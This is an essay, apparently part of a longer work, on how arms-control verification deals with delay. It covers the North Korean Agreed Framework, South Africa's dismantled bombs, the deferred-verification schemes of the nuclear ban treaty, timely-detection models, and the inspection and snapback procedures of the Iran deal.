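The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant for traces. The samples should have matched if North Korea had processed a single batch, but they didn't. Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, repeats the inspectors' analogy that they had found one red glove and one yellow glove, so the other glove of each pair had to be somewhere. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989. Albright says the undeclared plutonium was perhaps enough for one or two bombs.

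American satellite photographs suggested two places where North Korea might have hidden the extra waste. Trenches ran from the reprocessing plant to one of them. When inspectors asked to see the building there, the North Koreans drove them to a coal plant instead. After a weekend's wait, the North Koreans let them into the right building, but without their instruments. American intelligence had described a two-storey building, but the inspectors saw a one-storey military store with earth freshly piled around it.

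In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections of both sites, which its agreement with North Korea allowed. North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which it later suspended. In May 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon without letting the IAEA select rods and set them aside for measurement. Measurements could have shown whether the rods had been in the reactor since it started, as North Korea claimed, or had replaced an earlier load that North Korea had secretly reprocessed. The IAEA called the resulting situation "irreversible".

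The same rods contained enough plutonium for five or six more bombs. Albright recalls that, with war looking possible, governments shifted their attention from the plutonium North Korea might already possess to the plutonium it could soon get.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on October 21, 1994. In the text, reproduced in IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 Between the United States of America* (1994), the United States agreed to arrange for two light-water power reactors, with a target date of 2003. American officials considered this type less useful for making bombs. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors'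 financing and construction.

In return, North Korea would stop work at five nuclear sites within a month and dismantle them by the time the new reactors were complete. It would resolve the question of its past plutonium when "a significant portion" of the reactor project was finished, but before it received the key nuclear components. A supply agreement in December 1995 defined that portion as the first reactor's containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings, without the reactor's major systems.

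Neither text gave a date for the inspections. The chief American negotiator told GAO that the United States hadn't wanted to commit to a delivery schedule. Officials in Washington expected full inspection to begin around 1999.

Meanwhile the IAEA kept inspectors in the country to monitor the freeze. By 1998 they could do the following:

| Site or material | What inspectors could do | What North Korea refused or postponed |
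|---|---|---|
| Small reactor, fuel plant and reprocessing plant | Use seals and cameras, and visit some areas at 20 to 60 minutes' notice | Wiping surfaces in the reprocessing plant for traces |
| Two larger, unfinished reactors | Compare photographs a few times a year | Full information about parts already made |
| The 8,000 fuel rods | Confirm that they were used fuel and watch their storage | Measuring their plutonium |
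| Liquid waste tanks | Ask North Korea about the valves | Instruments to show whether anyone altered the waste |
| Smaller sites outside the freeze | Measure the nuclear material | Wiping surfaces for traces |

The IAEA was confident that work at the five sites had stopped. It was much less confident about the waste tanks, where pipes that inspectors couldn't reach might have let North Korea remove or dilute the evidence. North Korea answered that the tanks concerned its past, which it didn't have to discuss yet. The State Department thought that a duty to preserve evidence was "implicit" in North Korea's promise to cooperate fully with the monitoring. GAO found no such duty in the text.

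North Korea also insisted on running part of its reprocessing plant briefly every month. It said the machinery needed maintenance in case the agreement collapsed and it wanted to start again.

### What the fuel rods could still show

US Department of Energy officials told GAO that inspectors could measure the plutonium in the rods whenever North Korea allowed it. Evidence of how long a rod had been in the reactor would not last as long, because it came partly from short-lived fission products. One isotope commonly used for this, caesium-134, has a half-life of about two years. About 15% of the caesium-134 in the rods in May 1994 would have remained at the end of 1999, when the officials had hoped to be inspecting, and about 6% at the end of 2002. Inspectors could still cut up rods and analyse them in a laboratory, but at much greater expense.

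Between 1996 and 2000, Americans helped put the rods into steel canisters. The IAEA wanted to measure each rod as it was loaded, but North Korea said it was too soon. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on North Korea at the Energy Department and spoke alongside Albright in 2000, recalled that the North Koreans kept trying to mix up the baskets. He thought the canisters would now preserve whatever evidence of the rods' history remained. That was probably true of the metal, which had been corroding in dirty water, but not of the short-lived isotopes, which would keep decaying.

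Delaying the results instead of the measurements would have avoided much of this loss. The IAEA could have measured the rods in 1996 and kept the figures sealed until the reactor buildings were ready. North Korea might well have refused. It had already complained that the IAEA was using intelligence from a hostile state, so it had little reason to believe the figures would stay secret.

### The collapse

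Construction fell far behind schedule. Workers broke ground in August 1997, and by 2000 Albright expected inspections to begin in about 2004. Wolfsthal thought North Korea might not need the key nuclear components until 2007. Each construction delay also postponed the inspection, while the isotopes continued to decay.

By 2002 the United States and North Korea were arguing about when inspection had to start. According to NTI, American officials said inspection could take three to four years, so it had to begin early or the reactors would stand half-built while inspectors worked. North Korea, which President George W. Bush had included in his "axis of evil" that January, was reluctant and feared that the United States wouldn't finish the reactors.

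The agreement ended in a dispute over uranium enrichment. In October 2002 Washington announced that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, which could give it a bomb without using the frozen sites. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* reports that North Korea at first denied making the admission. Oil shipments to North Korea stopped in November. On December 12 North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, and on December 31 the inspectors left.

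In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It restarted the reactor soon afterwards, said later that year that it had reprocessed the 8,000 rods, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The full inspection promised in 1994 never began.

### Was it a good bargain?

Defenders of the agreement can point to the eight years during which the known plutonium programme was frozen. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* noted that the nuclear parts of the deal kept moving forward despite periodic deadlocks. The small reactor could make roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so the freeze kept about eight bombs' worth from being made, on top of the five or six already in the rods. The two unfinished reactors would have added many more. By comparison, the dispute over past plutonium production concerned one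 or two bombs' worth.

American officials also told GAO that the order of steps protected the United States, because if North Korea broke its promise to open its records, it would have only some oil and the "empty shells" of two reactors. The officials were right about the shells, since North Korea never received the nuclear components.

Critics said in 1994 that the Agreed Framework rewarded North Korea for breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike other members of the treaty, North Korea would not have to disclose its past nuclear activities for many years. American officials acknowledged to GAO that North Korea saw this delay as leverage to make the United States keep its commitments. North Korea also kept its spent fuel rods and reprocessing plant, so in 2003 it could resume its plutonium program almost where it had stopped.

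The postponement left the question about old plutonium unanswered. It also left inspectors with no practical way to look for an enrichment plant, because North Korea didn't have to accept special inspections at undeclared sites until full compliance fell due. Inspectors might not have found a plant anyway, since enrichment plants can be small and easy to hide.

The freeze was probably worth the delay in verification. The officials who negotiated it said North Korea wouldn't accept earlier verification, and the alternative could have been a war. But the agreement would have been better with a clause on preserving evidence. Without one, North Korea could refuse instruments on the waste tanks and claim to be complying.

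North Korea provided records of the same history in a later negotiation, giving American diplomats 18,000 pages from the reactor and the reprocessing plant in May 2008. The talks broke down that December over how to verify North Korea's new declaration, including whether inspectors could take samples. No one outside North Korea has confirmed how much plutonium it had separated by 1992.

### South Africa's missing bombs

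South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle them all. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and by September 6 officials had melted down the bombs' highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. The country's agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later, so the first IAEA inspectors found uranium ingots and no bombs.

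De Klerk announced on March 24, 1993, that the bombs had existed. By then, officials had destroyed most of the secret documents. South Africa had declared its uranium on time, in October 1991, but delayed explaining how it came to have so much. The stock was too large to be fuel for a research reactor, according to Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team. His account appears in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of inspectors' recollections from PNNL, an American government laboratory. He was relieved by the announcement because the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself.

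The inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium. Their main method was a material balance, which works because the amount of uranium-235 that goes into an enrichment plant must equal the amount that comes out in the product and the leftovers, called tails.

Suppose a plant of very roughly South Africa's size takes in 200 tonnes of natural uranium over its lifetime, of which 0.711%, or 1,422 kilograms, is uranium-235. The owner declares 1,000 kilograms of product at 90%, containing 900 kilograms of uranium-235, and 199 tonnes of waste, or tails, at 0.2%, containing 398. These add up to 1,298 kilograms, so 124 are missing, enough for about two bombs of the South African kind. But if the tails really averaged 0.26%, they contain nearly all of the missing uranium-235 and the owner is honest. Inspectors could therefore mistake an error of 0.06 percentage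 points in measuring the tails for the diversion of enough uranium for two bombs.

The IAEA's calculations in 1992 showed apparent discrepancies of this kind at both South African enrichment plants. To explain them, the team went through thousands of operating records and recalculated 15 years of production with hand calculators. The records survived only because plant staff had ignored a rule to discard old files. Laboratories in several countries dated samples of the records' paper and ink, and their results agreed. The inspectors also tried to measure the uranium in thousands of waste drums stored on a hillside.

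The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that this work had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs. The team judged the declared amount consistent with what went into the plant and with what the plant could have produced.

To check the bombs themselves, the inspectors matched the numbers on some of the parts, which South Africa had kept, to a logbook for each weapon. The South Africans didn't want foreign weapons experts studying the design, so access was tightly limited. Perricos chose a Norwegian colleague who had learned Dutch and could follow the Afrikaans, and they spent about four days in a vault checking papers. Afterwards trucks took the records into the desert and the team watched them burn. Burning the records made it harder to rebuild the bombs, but also harder for later inspectors to repeat the check. The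 IAEA kept the team's notes in its director-general's safe.

Some details of South Africa's program remained unconfirmed. The country had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because officials had considered it ordinary metal. It also had no record of how the non-nuclear components of the first device, built only for a demonstration test, were taken apart. In September 1993 the discrepancy at the second enrichment plant was still unexplained, though that plant was designed to produce uranium that was unsuitable for bombs.

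The IAEA found no sign that South Africa had hidden anything, but it didn't state until 2010, 19 years after the first declaration, that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017, *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*). Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections quoted in the paper, blamed part of the wait on the decision to dismantle first and verify later.

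This was still a much better result than in North Korea, or in Iraq, which destroyed weapons in 1991 without reliable records. South Africa's government wanted to be believed and let inspectors go anywhere at any time. No rival was giving up its own weapons based on what the inspectors found. Few states in an arms race would cooperate as fully, so South Africa shows what a late check can achieve under unusually good conditions.

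### The nuclear ban treaty's two routes

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017, bans nuclear weapons outright for its members. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Such a state could destroy its weapons first and then join, as South Africa did with the NPT, or join first and then destroy them under an agreed plan, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do.

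The treaty lets a state destroy its nuclear weapons before or after joining. A new member must declare within 30 days whether it has or used to have nuclear weapons, whereas de Klerk's government in South Africa waited 20 months. A state that destroyed its weapons before joining must help an international authority confirm that its weapons programme has ended permanently. A state that joins first must take its weapons out of operation immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan for destroying them. In 2022 the members set a ten-year deadline for the destruction.

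Destroying warheads before verification appeals to the owner because no foreigner sees one and the state can change its mind until the last one is gone. This approach might suit a country with few warheads and good records. Mian and colleagues think that for the United States or Russia, verifying afterward could take decades and leave large uncertainties. When Mian and colleagues wrote, each country had about 7,000 warheads and had produced tens of thousands.

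A small percentage error matters much more when the stockpile is large. South Africa made about a tonne of highly enriched uranium, and 1% of that is too little for one of its bombs. The world had about 510 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2017. A 1% error would be 5.1 tonnes, enough for more than 600 bombs at the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms each.

Joining first lets inspectors count the warheads and follow them to destruction, but it brings foreigners close to the designs. Podvig and Rodgers (2017), in *Deferred Verification*, offer a way around this, originally for a treaty to stop the production of material for bombs. VCDNP's *Deferred Verification* (2019), a summary of a talk by Podvig in Vienna, explains the steps:

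1. The state divides all its plutonium and enriched uranium into an open segment, which inspectors can check, and a closed one, which they can't. The warheads are in the closed segment.
2. It declares the exact amount in the closed segment and may never add to it.
3. As it dismantles warheads, it melts or converts the material into a form that gives nothing away and moves it to the open segment, where inspectors measure it.
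4. When the closed segment is empty, inspectors can go in and look.

The state makes its full declaration at the start, and inspectors check it later without ever needing to see a warhead. This is one of the better cases for delay because the material they want to measure doesn't decay noticeably in the meantime, unlike the caesium in North Korea's fuel rods.

The scheme is weaker against a state that understates its total. Suppose a state declares 100 tonnes of plutonium in the closed segment but has 103, and moves 10 tonnes out every year. Inspectors will find what they expect for ten years. At the end the state will still have 3 tonnes, enough for 375 bombs, and will have had ten years to find a hiding place outside the closed segment. Patton and Glaser's reply, also called *Deferred Verification*, examines this sort of cheating. Inspectors can look for it with nuclear archaeology, which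 estimates past production from physical traces in old reactors and plants, but those estimates also have errors.

Better records would reduce the errors on either route. Mian and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to start documenting now how they assemble, move and dismantle warheads, in a form that inspectors would later find credible. The records could stay secret for now. A state that waits until it decides to disarm will have to rely on whatever files its officials happened to keep.

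## Timely detection: how long a check can wait

Plutonium in a sealed store can still be weighed in ten years, but a rival that has disarmed in the meantime may not be able to wait that long. When the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, told senators that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty in any "militarily significant way", the United States should find out early enough to respond and deny it the benefit. American officials call this standard effective verification. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* applied it to New START in 2010. In the White House's *Message to the Senate on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2011), President Obama certified that the United States would have timely warning if Russia prepared to exceed the treaty's limits.

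Written as a condition, the standard is:

detection lag + time to confirm and respond ≤ time to a significant advantage

Inspectors can shorten only the detection lag. How long a cheating state needs to gain a significant advantage depends largely on the other state's forces. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by cheating on New START, because American submarines at sea would survive however many extra warheads Russia had. The United States could also respond quickly by putting stored warheads back on its missiles. With forces like these, even fairly slow inspections can be timely.

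A treaty's own rules can also delay the advantage of cheating. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze admitted that no inspection system could rule out a few missiles hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union. But the treaty banned flight tests, so the Soviets would have less and less reason to trust any missiles they hid.

As arsenals approach zero, each hidden weapon matters more, and the time needed to gain a significant advantage can shrink almost to nothing. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, thought that China could secretly add material for 30 bombs to an arsenal of 200 to 300 without entirely upsetting the balance, but that material for even one or two would matter in a country that is supposed to have none.

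In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* reviews the violations that Washington found under the INF Treaty, including two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed and some errors in the Soviet data. He judges that six of the listed violations had no military significance and resulted mostly from sloppiness and disagreements about procedure.

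A more serious case involved 72 short-range SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. It said it had done so before the treaty took effect in June 1988. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, more than a year and a half after that date, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its share. The missiles amounted to about 4% of the number the Soviet Union destroyed, so the delay probably did little harm, but a larger force might have stayed hidden in the same way. American negotiators hadn't asked about missiles in allied hands, partly because they didn't want to discuss West Germany's Pershings.

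Confirming a violation also takes time, and a government that doesn't wait for confirmation may accuse an honest state. In 1987 Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, says that American analysts had not allowed enough for the difference in rock between the two countries' test sites. The first President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after Americans had taken measurements at the Soviet site.

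### Eight months to find out

Suppose state A starts hiding missiles the day after an inspection and needs 12 months to gain a significant advantage. State B needs 4 months to confirm the violation and respond, so it must detect it by the end of the eighth month. Each inspection has a 50% chance of catching the violation.

| Inspections | Delay before B gets the results | Inspections that count | Chance that B knows in time |
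|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | None | Months 3 and 6 | 75% |
| Every 3 months | 3 months | Month 3 | 50% |
| Every 3 months | 6 months | None | 0% |
| Every month | 3 months | Months 1 to 5 | 97% |

Monthly inspections with a three-month delay give B a better chance of detecting a violation than quarterly inspections with no delay. A might accept this exchange if it mainly worries that B will learn where its missiles are today. The exchange would be a poor one for A if it worries more about having foreigners on its bases, because inspectors would come 12 times a year instead of four. The exchange also requires inspectors, or sealed records, that both sides trust to keep the results secret for three months.

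The 97% figure assumes that the inspections are independent. But A might have an even chance of finding a hiding place that inspectors will never discover. Each inspection would still catch half of all violations on average, but five inspections would be no better than one, and B's chance of knowing in time would be 50%.

Real inspections probably fall between these cases. The Senate report considers a Russian plan to put extra warheads only on submarines or mobile missiles that are away from base when inspectors come. A single inspection could easily miss the extra warheads. But missiles and submarines have to return for maintenance, and New START gave every missile a serial number, so after several visits inspectors would notice if some missiles were never at base.

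### Iklé's question

B may learn of a violation in time and still do nothing useful about it. Iklé raised this problem in the title of his 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" A year earlier, in the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001) explains that Iklé distinguished two military responses to cheating. A restorative response returns the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. A punitive response goes further and leaves the cheat worse off than if it had complied, for example by starting a military build-up that the cheat can't match.

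Suppose cheating is worth 100 to A if B doesn't find out in time, and 0 if B finds out and only restores the old balance. Cheating then has a positive expected value for A even if B has a 97% chance of detecting it in time. To deter A, B's response must also include a penalty. With a 97% chance of detection, a penalty of a little over 3 is enough, but it has to be over 33 with a 75% chance and over 100 with a 50% chance. If the results always arrive too late, no threatened response will deter A. A delay that lowers the chance of timely detection therefore requires a harsher punishment, which B may be less willing to carry out.

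Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to be hard to sustain, because the injured state might not want to endanger its other plans. He had little faith in world opinion either, since people soon forget.

Responses to violations have had mixed results. When the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for attacks. The publicity somewhat damaged Soviet prestige, according to the Senate report, and Moscow eventually closed or converted most of its biological weapons programme. It also admitted that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty limiting missile defences, and corrected the violation. Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

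Treaties with many members have an additional problem, because a violation may threaten only the cheat's neighbours. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments little interest in Iraq's. An accuser also needs other governments to believe its evidence. Several American accusations in the 1980s and 1990s failed to convince allies, although some allies may have found it easier to question the evidence than to join in sanctions. Time spent persuading other governments counts as response time in Nitze's condition.

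### Longer delays need smaller steps

Delay also makes cheating more tempting. The earlier formula for the largest safe step assumed that B discovers cheating after one period. Suppose instead that discovery takes L periods and that A gains g in each of them. If A cheats, it gets v + g for L periods and nothing afterwards, while if it complies it gets v in every period. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

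g ≤ v × dᴸ/(1 − dᴸ)

With v at 20, d at 0.9 and each hidden missile worth 1 per period, as before, the results for a force of 1,000 missiles are:

| Periods before discovery | Largest safe step | Steps needed to scrap 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 6 |
| 2 | 85 | 12 |
| 4 | 38 | 27 |
| 8 | 15 | 67 |

In this model, long delays in verification make disarmament slow. If the two states take one step a year, waiting eight years for proof instead of one lengthens the programme from six years to 67.

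The model understates the risk of delay because it assumes that A hides one step's worth of missiles and then stops. If A instead cheats on every step until B finds out, the hidden missiles and A's benefits from them accumulate. The largest safe step then falls to 16 missiles when discovery takes four periods, and to fewer than four when it takes eight.

In the model, B is also certain to discover cheating after L periods and never raises a false alarm. If B might never discover it, the steps have to be even smaller. A false alarm would make B lose a valuable agreement by mistake, because the only response in the model is to end the agreement for good. A real government would probably investigate first or withhold a single step, which is safer for an honest partner but gives a cheat more time.

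The assumption most likely to cause disaster is that A stops benefiting from a hidden missile once B discovers it. If A can use the delay to build a force that B can't resist, ending the agreement no longer hurts A, and even a very small step may be unsafe. The formula is useful only if Nitze's condition already holds.

### The IAEA's deadlines

The IAEA has quantified timely detection. According to an IAEA training course, inspections under the agency's standard NPT agreement aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in a timely way, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for material lost in processing. For each kind of material, the agency estimates the conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn the material into the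 metal parts of a bomb, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

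The first two rows fail Nitze's condition. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have a bomb about three weeks before the goal required detection. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides critical of the agency's guidelines, concludes that timely detection is impossible for such material. It also calls the significant quantities too large, and the Nagasaki bomb did contain only about 6 kg of plutonium.

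Even where the goal matches the conversion time, it leaves no time to respond. The agency defends this by saying that its other assumptions are very cautious. According to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the estimates assume that the state has already built every secret plant it needs, tested the processes, and made and tested all the other parts of the bomb. Few states would be so well prepared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to seize the enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel and hoped to have a bomb in about six months, far longer than the IAEA's estimate for uranium metal. War stopped it first. But a better-prepared state would be faster, and inspectors should worry most about such a state.

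The agency also lacks the resources to meet its goals everywhere. Patrick Roberts points out in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the goals cover hundreds of sites where the risk is very low. The IAEA is moving towards judging each country as a whole, and it accepts longer detection times where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work. Inspections of an ordinary power reactor can then fall from four a year to one. This frees inspectors to look for hidden plants, whose detection was the main weakness of the older system, but it makes the agency more dependent on having judged the country correctly. Roberts finds little evidence that the IAEA has ever stopped a diversion in time.

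### The Iran deal: buying a year

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cut back the country's nuclear programme so that inspections would be fast enough to detect a violation in time, rather than relying only on faster inspections. Iran agreed to the deal in Vienna on July 14, 2015, with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union.

The measure used for Iran was breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the nuclear deal, American officials estimated this at two to three months, and they wanted to extend it to at least a year. Building a usable weapon would take additional months, perhaps more than a year, but that work is much easier to hide than a large enrichment plant.

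A rough calculation reproduces the one-year figure. Making a bomb's worth of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the measure engineers use for enrichment. The deal let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, each doing about 0.9 units a year, for a total of about 4,550 a year. Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%, which would reduce the work by about 950 units. The centrifuges could do the remaining work, about 4,450 units, in a little under 12 months.

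Inspectors could easily detect a violation at the declared plants within the year available. They had daily access to the main plant at Natanz, where instruments continuously measured enrichment levels. The IAEA was also to monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25, so that Iran would have to hide a whole supply chain to run a secret plant.

Sanctions relief came in stages, beginning with an interim deal in November 2013 that gave Iran back $4.2 billion of its frozen money in eight instalments over six months. Some instalments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted part of its more highly enriched uranium. Schelling recommended small, matched steps of this kind.

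The steps in the 2015 deal were much larger. Iran first had to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, send about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium abroad, and fill the core of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete. On January 16, 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken these steps. The same day, the United States and the European Union lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions, and Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars.

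After that, most of the schedule depended on fixed dates. The UN arms embargo was to end in October 2020, its restrictions on missiles in October 2023, and the rest of the UN measures in October 2025. Iran's own limits would also expire, the cap on centrifuges after ten years and the caps on enrichment and the uranium stock after 15. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by about the thirteenth year. Supporters replied that Iran would still be bound by the NPT and more thorough IAEA inspections, but those inspections would no longer provide a year's warning.

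### Twenty-four days

Iran had hidden nuclear plants before, so the inspectors also needed a way into undeclared sites. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that Iran promised to apply, they could ask for access on 24 hours' notice. The 2015 deal added a procedure for cases in which Iran objected:

1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request for access to settle the matter between themselves.
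2. If they failed, a joint commission had another 7 days to decide what Iran must do. It had eight members, and five votes were enough, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China.
3. Iran then had 3 days to comply.

The 24-day total is more than five times the 108 hours allowed in a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, compared it to giving a drug dealer 24 days' notice of a search. Critics also noted that the 24 days began only when the IAEA requested access. The agency first had to ask Iran for an explanation, and the deal set no deadline for that exchange.

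The Obama administration answered that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. Iran's history mostly supports this. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a Tehran workshop for months while it renovated the building, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. In 2020 it refused access to two other sites from January until late summer, and inspectors found uranium particles at both. At Lavizan-Shian, however, Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors arrived in 2004, and their samples showed nothing.

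The critics were right about work that doesn't involve uranium. In 24 days a team could easily remove computers used to simulate a bomb, or equipment for testing ordinary explosives, although even 24 hours might be long enough to move a computer. The 24-day deadline was still better than the situation in North Korea, where the IAEA had no deadline at all.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements out of 100, based partly on whether a state can delay or refuse an inspection. The Iran deal scored 48.82, the fourth-highest, and START I scored 58.69. These scores describe what the texts allow. Nobody ever used the deal's 24-day procedure, so there is no record of how it would have worked against a determined Iran.

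### Snapback

If Iran violated the deal, the other parties could restore UN sanctions through a procedure called snapback. A complaint would first go through up to 35 days of talks. The complaining state could then notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so Russia and China couldn't block the sanctions by themselves.

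The 24 days for access and the 65 days for snapback add up to 89 days. With a breakout time of a year, that left about nine months for detecting the violation and for the sanctions to have an effect. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two or three months, and the procedure alone could have used up all of it.

The United States was the first party to abandon the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Timely detection does not protect against a partner that leaves openly. Snapback did not help Iran either, and it could respond only by cutting back its own compliance.

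Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's limits in announced steps from 2019. In July of that year it passed the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Enriching a bomb's worth of uranium from 60% to 90% takes only about 2% of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium. In February 2023 an American defence official told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days.

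These violations were detected almost immediately because Iran announced them itself, but the response took more than six years. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but didn't trigger snapback until August 28, 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. UN sanctions returned a month later, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

The Europeans had reasons to wait. For much of that time they hoped to revive the deal, and Iran had threatened to leave the NPT if the sanctions came back. Snapback was so severe that it was hard to use against any single small violation. By the time the violations had become large in total, breakout time was far shorter than the snapback procedure. A milder response that governments could have used in 2019 might have deterred Iran better, but probably nothing short of American sanctions relief would have brought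 it back into compliance.

### What the inspectors lost

In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal. The IAEA's cameras went on recording at several sites, but Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the sanctions ended. This was a form of delayed verification. The sanctions stayed, the IAEA didn't get the recordings, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras.

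By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors knew much less about its centrifuges. Kelsey Davenport writes in *The U.S. War on Iran* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that from 2021 Iran could have made more centrifuges than the IAEA saw installed. Iran had also declared a third enrichment plant, at Esfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it for the first time on June 13, 2025, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

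Eight days later the United States bombed the deeply buried plant at Fordow. It also attacked Natanz and the tunnel entrances at Esfahan, where Iran stored part of the 60% uranium. The IAEA and American intelligence judged that Fordow could no longer operate. But Iran had told the IAEA on June 16 that it was taking special measures to protect its nuclear materials. The 60% uranium was in canisters about the size of a scuba tank, so Iran may have moved some of it before the American strikes.

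The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and hit Natanz soon afterwards. The IAEA had still not been able to visit the sites bombed in June. On March 9 its director-general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed that a little over 200 kg of the 60% uranium was underground at Esfahan, enough for about five bombs after further enrichment. He was less specific about the rest, which might have been at Natanz or Fordow, under rubble, or somewhere inspectors had never been. American officials were reportedly confident they would notice any attempt to remove uranium from Esfahan, but this would not help them find material that had already left.

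A supporter of the strikes could argue that inspections had stopped being timely long before. When breakout takes 12 days, governments have less than two weeks to confirm a violation and respond, even if inspectors find it on the first day. Destroying the enrichment plants made any future breakout slower, but this gives other governments more time to respond only if they notice when enrichment starts. The bombing also left the IAEA unable to confirm where the uranium was, and Iran probably kept some centrifuges and certainly kept the knowledge to make more.

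Trump also suggested sending troops to seize the uranium. Davenport warns that this could complicate the IAEA's later accounting, because inspectors would have to work out what the soldiers had removed as well as what Iran had kept. She suggests agreeing with the agency beforehand on how to document anything the soldiers took.

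## Sealed declarations opened in stages

A Verifier needs a complete declaration at the start, because every later inspection is a check on it, but the Prover may see the same document as a list of targets. The Soviet Union once wanted to disclose its chemical weapons gradually, but gradual disclosure lets a state change its account as it goes. France proposed a sealed envelope, which needs a guard whom both sides trust. With modern cryptography, the Verifier can hold the sealed declaration itself without being able to read it.

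The danger of a declaration depends on its detail. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) sorts declarations of nuclear weapons into four levels: the total number, the number of each type, the number at each site, and a list of every weapon with its serial number and location. It found no persuasive security reason for the five recognised nuclear powers to hide their totals. Only the last two levels would show an enemy where to aim. Yet Russia declined to discuss an American draft of June 1995 that asked mostly for totals, to be shared in confidence. Some of the reluctance to declare evidently has causes other than the fear of revealing targets, and a better method of sealing declarations won't remove it.

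### Hashes and random numbers

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. One common standard, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who hashes the same word gets the same code. But the only known way to work back from a code to the file is by guessing, and nobody is known to have found two files with the same SHA-256 code.

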